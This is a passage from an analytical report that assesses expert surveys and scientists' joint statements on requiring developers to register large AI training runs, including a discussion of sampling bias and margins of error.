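This is a good defence of using the survey to decide what to work on next. Specifying a threshold, a deadline and an authority for each of 50 practices would have made the questionnaire much longer, and respondents might have rejected a good idea because they disagreed with one detail. But the answers can't show that experts support, for example, a 30-day notice for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, because the statement they rated mentions neither figure. The survey also had no question on whether registration would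 reduce risk, which a different group of experts was asked in 2024.

When asked to suggest further practices, some respondents named possible recipients for this kind of information besides a government. One proposed that labs report the size of their clusters and their training plans to each other, to avoid false impressions of how much compute and capability competitors have. Another wanted labs to report to an international non-governmental organisation committed to human rights and democratic values.

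### Whom the 51 experts represent

Schuett and colleagues concede that they probably favoured people they already knew when choosing whom to invite, and that those who replied may have differed from those who didn't. They also focused on people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and the first Unjournal reviewer worried that this produced too many safety-minded respondents. Such people probably find a register of large training runs more attractive than AI researchers in general do, so the bias most likely raised the level of support the survey measured.

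A reader used to opinion polls may want a margin of error. The usual formula for a random sample, with p as the share who agreed and n as the number of respondents, gives:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.784 × 0.216 ÷ 51) ≈ 0.113

The margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, which gives a range from 67% to 90%. Schuett and colleagues don't report this margin, but they plot a 95% confidence interval around each mean. With a standard error of 0.15, the interval for pre-registration runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.4.

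These ranges measure how much a result would vary if researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the same population. In this survey, the team picked the 92 invitees and 51 of them decided to reply, so neither step was random. The formula doesn't account for bias in the choice of invitees. Inviting another thousand people in the same way would have shrunk the margin of error to a few points without changing the bias.

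In its *Disclosure Standards*, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, says that researchers should report sampling error for random samples. It allows them to give a measure of precision for other samples only if they define it and describe the method in detail. Its earlier guidance, AAPOR (2016), lists the formula above among several common approaches for non-random samples, so researchers may use it, but readers need to know that it assumes random sampling.

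Even experienced pollsters are inconsistent about this. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 people who had presented or published at AI conferences, and 1,013 completed the survey in 2024. Pew says the answers represent only those who responded, because no definitive record exists of who the country's AI experts are, yet it reports a margin of sampling error of 3.1 points. That margin is much smaller than 11 points because Pew's sample is larger, but a much smaller share of the people it contacted took part.

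For the 92 people whom Schuett and colleagues invited, there is a more informative calculation. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, show how to find the range of possible results when nothing is known about the people who didn't answer. Their examples are election polls, but the method works here too. The lowest possible result assumes that none of the non-respondents would have agreed, and the highest assumes that all of them would have:

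lowest share = 40 ÷ 92 ≈ 43%

highest share = (40 + 41) ÷ 92 ≈ 88%

The 40 people who agreed were 43% of those invited. The midpoint of the range is about 66%, with 22 points on either side, which is twice the margin that the usual formula gives. Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the midpoint in such cases because it minimizes the largest possible error.

Both ends of the range are very unlikely, because the 41 non-respondents came from the same list as the people who answered, and some were probably busy. If only seven of those 41, about one in six, supported pre-registration, that would make a majority of all 92. So most of the invited experts probably liked the general idea in 2023, even if the true share was well below 78%.

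The calculation doesn't cover experts the team didn't invite. Schuett and colleagues suggest that future surveys include more junior researchers, as well as people from safety engineering and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Engineers from those industries may be used to telling a regulator about their plans in advance, and might find pre-registration less controversial than the lab staff did. Machine-learning researchers with little interest in AGI might be more hostile to pre-registration. The survey doesn't provide enough data to estimate either group's view.

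## Later surveys and joint statements by experts

In August 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts whether registering large training runs would reduce risk, a question the 2023 survey had left out. Another survey that autumn asked whom a company should notify when it crosses a compute threshold. No survey since then seems to have asked AI experts about pre-registration itself. In joint statements, groups of prominent scientists have also called for registers, though only one statement mentions registering training runs.

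### Would registration reduce risk?

Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people, chosen for their publications, positions and reputation. Of these, 76 (25%) finished the survey, and another 29 started it but did not finish. The team attributes this partly to the summer holidays and the length of the questionnaire.

About 38% of the respondents specialised in AI safety. The rest worked on discrimination and bias, democratic processes, critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Most came from academia or non-profits, and only six worked in industry. Almost half of the respondents to the 2023 survey had worked at AGI labs, so the 2024 results reflect far less of the opinion of those who would have to file.

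Each expert rated 27 measures against four risks:

- disruption of critical sectors, such as digital infrastructure
- harm to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and other serious risks to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

In each of the 108 ratings, the expert said how far they agreed that the measure "would effectively reduce" the risk if the companies behind general-purpose models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP adopted it. The experts could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". Afterwards they chose the combination of ten measures they thought would work best.

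The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. For pre-registration, this sets aside many practical difficulties, because it means that developers file on time and truthfully and that officials understand the filings. But it leaves open what the regulator may do next, so one expert could have pictured an office that only reads filings and another an office that can order a developer to improve its security.

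The answers therefore measure how effective the experts expected a well-run scheme to be, not whether they wanted one. An expert could believe that registration would reduce the danger of biological weapons but oppose it because of the cost, or because officials might abuse it. Another could favour a register because it would help the government write better laws, while expecting it to do little about any of the four risks.

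Uuk and colleagues warn that the agreement percentages should not necessarily be read as direct endorsements, since the survey didn't fully consider costs or wider consequences. Several participants also complained that a measure's effectiveness depended on big "ifs", such as whether anyone could verify compliance. The team accepts that the survey may have overestimated the practical impact of some measures. For these reasons, comparing its percentages with the 78.4% who agreed with pre-registration in 2023 can't show whether support has risen or fallen.

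### The eight priority measures

Uuk and colleagues recommend eight of the 27 measures as priorities, and pre-registration is not among them. They chose the eight by how strongly the experts agreed that each measure would work against all four risks, and by how often the experts included it in their top ten.

| Priority measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce risk (lowest and highest of the four risks) |
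|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| External assessment of how companies test their models | 63–83% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as board risk committees | 59–79% |
| Limits on risk or capabilities, set by a third party, that halt development | 51–78% |
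| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

More than 40% of the experts put each of these measures in their top ten. Pre-registration presumably did worse on at least one of the two criteria, but the experts may still have considered it useful. Nineteen measures were not on the list, including advanced information security, which one expert called a "no-brainer".

The first criterion also puts pre-registration at a disadvantage, because a priority measure had to do well against all four risks. A register of large runs might help a government prepare for a model that can assist with biological weapons, but it has little to do with bias, which small models also show. The survey also had no separate category for losing control of a model during development, which is one of the main reasons for wanting notice before training.

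Risk assessment before training is also absent from the list, although assessment before deployment is near the top. In their comments, multiple experts doubted that anyone can forecast a model's capabilities accurately before developing it. In 2023, 48 of 51 experts had agreed that labs should assess risks before training. The two groups consisted of different people, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with experts endorsing a precaution while doubting how much it will achieve.

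At least 91% of the experts considered each measure feasible. The measures most often judged infeasible were identity checks on users (9%), techniques for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge (8%) and sharing safety cases with regulators (7%), so at most 7% of the experts, or about five people, judged pre-registration infeasible.

But "not feasible" had a narrow meaning in this survey. Experts were supposed to choose it if the science or technology behind a measure was too immature, and companies need no new science to register a training run. The answers don't show whether a parliament would pass the law or whether a government could hire the staff. The 91% also seems to include everyone who didn't choose "not feasible", even those who didn't know.

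The low response rate limits all these percentages. The method that Dominitz and Manski use for election polls shows by how much. Take the best result in the table, the 91% who agreed that incident reporting would reduce one of the risks. That is about 69 of the 76 respondents, and the other 227 people invited could have had any opinion:

lowest share = 69 ÷ 303 ≈ 23%

highest share = (69 + 227) ÷ 303 ≈ 98%

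The true share among all 303 is probably far from 23%. Still, the range is 75 percentage points wide, compared with 45 in the 2023 survey, because many more people didn't answer.

### What the experts wrote about pre-registration

The written comments explain more about pre-registration than its absence from the priority list does. Uuk and colleagues summarise them without exact counts.

| Comment | How many experts, in the summary's words |
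|---|---|
| It could improve transparency, allow government oversight and help assess risks early | Multiple |
| It could help prepare safeguards and prevent strategic surprises | Several |
| It may not work against bias or harm to democracy, which don't necessarily depend on the size of a model or run | Several |
| It needs international enforcement to be effective | Several |
| It may not reduce risk directly unless someone has the power to enforce rules or intervene | Some |
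| Its indirect effects could be valuable, such as better-informed regulators and a basis for later regulation | Some |
| It may matter more for existential risks or "lab accidents" than for the four risks in the survey | A couple |
| It could discourage experimentation | Individual experts |
| Outcomes are hard to predict from a description of the training alone | Individual experts |
| It could set off a race if the information became public | Individual experts |
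| It could be expensive for companies to comply with | Individual experts |
| Governments could abuse a "licence to compute" system | One |

Words like "multiple" and "several" have no fixed meaning here, so "several" could mean three people or ten. Uuk and colleagues had about 120 pages of comments on all the measures and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model, to help find patterns and shorten the summaries. People then checked the results, but Uuk and colleagues say mistakes may remain. Commenting was optional, and people with strong views may have written more.

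Even so, the comments suggest why experts might rate pre-registration as only moderately effective. Most of the benefits they mention are indirect, because they come from a regulator knowing more and being able to prepare earlier. The survey question was whether the measure itself reduces risk, so someone who thinks a filing helps only if officials act on it could reasonably have answered "neutral".

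When Uuk and colleagues asked experts for additional ideas, some suggested measures that go further than notice. These included licensing models, inspections by regulators, compulsory evaluations before training, and monitoring data centres to prevent frontier runs without a permit. The list doesn't show how many people made each suggestion.

### The pilot

Two months before the main survey, Uuk and colleagues asked 15 people at a conference in California to rate an earlier list of 37 measures, including pre-registration. The conference was held by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants rated how effective each measure was likely to be over the next five years, assuming a comprehensive, well-executed version.

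In the pilot, pre-registration was in neither the top five nor the bottom five, so it ranked somewhere between 6th and 32nd. With 15 respondents, one person changing their mind can easily move a measure several places. The pilot's second-highest measure, having a significant fraction of employees work on safety, isn't among the eight priorities in the main survey. Incident reporting, which did best in the main survey, wasn't in the pilot's top five. The pilot shows at most that this small group didn't consider pre-registration one of the best or worst ideas.

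### Whom to notify about a compute threshold

In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts about something closer to a legal duty. Their survey, published as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), presented 98 statements on thresholds, including some on what a company should do if it exceeds one. It used the same scale from -2 to 2 as the 2023 survey, which Jonas Schuett also led.

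The team invited 268 members of the expert network of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and 111 AI researchers from outside the network. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished. About 24% worked in the public sector, or roughly 28 people if the percentage refers to those who finished, whereas nobody in the 2023 survey reported working in government. However, the paper compares only the private sector with everyone else, so it doesn't show what the officials thought.

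The survey covered compute thresholds, capability thresholds, red lines and risk thresholds. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A risk threshold depends on the probability and severity of harm. The survey included statements on notification for all of these except risk thresholds. Experts rated whether a company that exceeded a threshold or red line should notify the government, and whether it should notify an independent public body, with the EU AI Office, the US Federal Trade Commission and AI safety institutes as examples.

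| Threshold exceeded | Mean agreement: notify an independent public body | Mean agreement: notify the government |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Capability threshold | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| Red line | 1.35 | 1.26 |

The experts slightly preferred an independent body in every case, by 0.09 to 0.14 points. The reason for the notice mattered more. Agreement was about 0.4 points higher for a dangerous-capability threshold than for a compute threshold, and about 0.6 points higher for a red line.

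The 2024 results suggest that naming an authority may not raise support by much. Experts that year had three named examples, but their mean agreement on notifying such a body about a compute threshold was only 0.79, compared with 1.06 for pre-registration in 2023, when the statement didn't name an authority. The samples and questions differ too much for this to disprove the guess that experts were lukewarm in 2023 because no authority was named.

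Timing is one reason not to read 0.65 or 0.79 as support for pre-registration. The statements concern a company that has already exceeded the threshold, so a developer could comply by notifying the authority in the last week of a run. On a separate survey question about when someone should evaluate whether a system exceeds any threshold, mean agreement was 1.46 for before deployment, 0.83 for during training and 0.46 for before training. But the low score for evaluation before training may reflect doubts about judging capabilities in advance rather than objections to early notice of a planned run's compute.

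The notification statements also begin with "if", so someone who thinks a compute threshold is a bad idea can still agree that a company should tell the authorities when it crosses one. Experts agreed only weakly on average that some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute (mean 0.28), and their opinions varied more on this than on any other statement. They agreed much more clearly that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk (1.20).

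They were more positive about using compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny, with a mean of 0.68. Heim and Koessler recommend this use, and it is the best case for a registration threshold. People from the private sector leaned slightly against this use, averaging -0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79.

That is a large gap, but Schuett and colleagues compared the sectors on up to 98 statements and don't report correcting for the number of comparisons. With 95% confidence intervals, about five statements would show a difference by chance alone. The private-sector group also includes many kinds of business, not only companies that train large models. In 2023, lab staff also rated pre-registration lower than academics did, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

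The experts seemed least sure about the number of compute thresholds. They tended to reject a single threshold (-0.53) but were close to neutral on having at least two (0.24). On the statement about at least two, 13.7% answered "I don't know", the highest share in the survey. These answers give little support to a proposal for one registration threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and another at 10²⁶.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI. By asking 98 questions about how to design thresholds, they may have implied that the answer was yes.

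They also ran a public consultation, in which 45 people took part. Of those who discussed compute thresholds, 26 wanted them to complement other kinds of threshold, three thought they were enough on their own and four strongly opposed them. The advantage participants mentioned most often (19 times) was that compute can be used to assess a system before it is developed and deployed, as pre-registration requires.

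Published research shows a similar division. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a "clear lack of consensus" on compute thresholds and argues that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should help experts settle such questions. Some researchers support the thresholds if governments design them well, some want to avoid them, and others would use them only with measures that track risk more closely.

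### Surveys about regulation in general

Support for more regulation of AI, which many surveys have found, can't be counted as support for registering training runs. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports surveys of elected officials from US counties, towns and townships, with 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

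The officials also rated specific policies that the country might adopt in response to AI between 2025 and 2050. Support was highest for stricter data privacy rules (80%) and lowest for a universal basic income (24%), which 58% opposed. Rules to make deployed AI systems safe, robust and fair had 72% support, stronger antitrust rules had 58%, and audits of AI used in hiring had 52%.

None of the policies that Hatz and colleagues highlight concerns registration, licensing or compute thresholds. The officials' support for registering training runs can't be inferred from their general support for regulation, because support for individual policies in the same survey varied by 56 percentage points. Support for registration could have been near the top of that range or well below half. Many officials might not have had a firm view, since 52% said they didn't feel informed enough to make decisions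 about AI in their own jobs.

An older survey of AI researchers has the same limitation. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and reports that they had high trust in international organisations. This might make them open to an international register, but they could trust an organisation without wanting to send it a company's training plans. The survey also predates the proposals described here for registering training runs.

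Two surveys from 2026 covered people closer to government, but on other topics. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, reports what foreign policy experts told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, about the world in 2035. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

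These are forecasts, and experts who are pessimistic may still want much stricter laws. But the forecasts affect how to read the 2024 results, because Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume a competent regulator. If the foreign policy experts are right, few countries will have one that can keep up. That might weaken registration less than other measures, because registration demands less of a regulator than testing models does.

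The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran the other 2026 survey, which covered 111 national security practitioners and policymakers (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). IST asked them to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against American leadership in AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for that leadership. One respondent complained of "little to no legal frameworks or guidelines for use". That respondent might welcome a register, but might equally have meant rules for how the armed forces use AI.

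### What scientists have asked governments to register

Joint statements are a different kind of evidence, because signatories choose to support a text publicly and by name. The best known on this subject come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China, the West and elsewhere.

At its first meeting, held near Oxford, IDAIS (2023) recommended "mandatory registration for the creation, sale or use of models" whose capabilities exceed a set level. The requirement would also cover open-source copies and derivatives of these models. "Creation" could well include training, but developers can't reliably predict which planned runs will produce a model above a capability threshold, and so which runs to register.

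The English and Chinese versions also differ on what regulators could do. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces both. In the English version, developers of the most advanced models should show "to regulators' satisfaction", during training and before deployment, that their systems won't cross certain red lines. In the Chinese version, they must show this to obtain the regulators' approval, which is much closer to licensing.

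The second meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024 and produced the statement that came closest to calling for pre-registration. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories urged governments to immediately set up national registers for "AI models and training runs" that exceed a certain level of compute or capability. They didn't specify that developers should register a run before it starts. They wanted registration to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" as well as information.

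The Beijing signatories included people from companies that such a register might cover. The project's own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Their support is interesting because people in industry may have more to lose from registration than academics do, but their signatures don't commit either company to anything.

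Six months later, in Venice, the emphasis moved back to models. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes an international body to make sure that countries adopt "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires". Training runs come up only in a passage on research, where the signatories hope that states will one day be able to verify each other's "declarations of significant training runs". This assumes that states will make such declarations, but the signatories don't explain who would have to report a run or when. The project's account of its 2025 meeting in Shanghai lists three demands, none of which is registration: safety assurance from developers, international red lines and systems that are safe by design.

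*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), an article with 25 authors that *Science* published in May 2024, calls for regulators to require "registration of key information on frontier AI systems and their data sets" throughout a system's life cycle. It also calls for monitoring of how companies develop models and use supercomputers. A life cycle could begin with the training plan, but the article doesn't ask for a filing before the run. It does call for outside auditors to have access from the start of a model's development, which would be hard to arrange if nobody outside the company knew that development was about to begin.

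| Text | What developers would register | Threshold | Does it require notice before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Oxford, October 2023 | Creation, sale or use of models | Capability | Not explicitly |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023; in *Science* May 2024 | Key information on systems and data sets | Frontier systems; no figure | Not explicitly, but covers the whole life cycle |
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Models and training runs | Compute or capability; no figure | Not explicitly |
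| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Models | None given for registration | No |

### Why signatures can't measure how common a view is

Unlike a survey, a joint statement doesn't show how many people disagreed or didn't answer. CHAI lists 19 signatories for the Oxford statement, but they could be 19 of 20 people who saw the text or 19 of 2,000. The organisers also decide whom to invite, and people who think the danger is exaggerated are unlikely to attend a meeting on preventing AI catastrophes.

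Experts who sign a joint statement may also not support every measure in it. The Oxford signatories called for registration, monitoring of data centres, independent audits, rapid shutdown procedures and spending a third of AI research budgets on safety. A scientist who cared mainly about safety funding could have signed despite doubts about registration. Respondents to the 2023 survey could judge each of its 50 practices separately.

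The word "consensus" in these texts can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues call their article a "short consensus paper", but write in the abstract that there is a lack of consensus on how extreme risks from AI arise and how to manage them. "Consensus paper" here means that the co-authors agreed with one another, which doesn't show that the wider field agrees.

The statements do show that some of the most respected AI researchers, from rival countries, were willing to call publicly for compulsory registration of some kind. Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Their names would probably be more useful than a survey mean of 1.06 to a government defending a register in parliament.

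The numbers of people in the statements and surveys can't simply be added together, because many took part in more than one. Ten of the 19 Oxford signatories also signed both 2024 statements, and eight of the *Science* article's 25 authors signed at least one of these three statements. Gillian Hadfield signed all three, co-wrote the article, answered the 2023 survey and worked on two of the registry proposals.

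The surveys are also connected. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both the 2023 survey and the one by Uuk and colleagues, which Schuett reviewed before publication. Respondents to the Uuk survey included Haydn Belfield, who has argued for advance notice of frontier runs, and Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the defence of compute thresholds. It makes sense to ask such people because they have thought about the subject more than almost anyone, but the thousands of AI researchers who have never written about governance are largely missing from all of this evidence.
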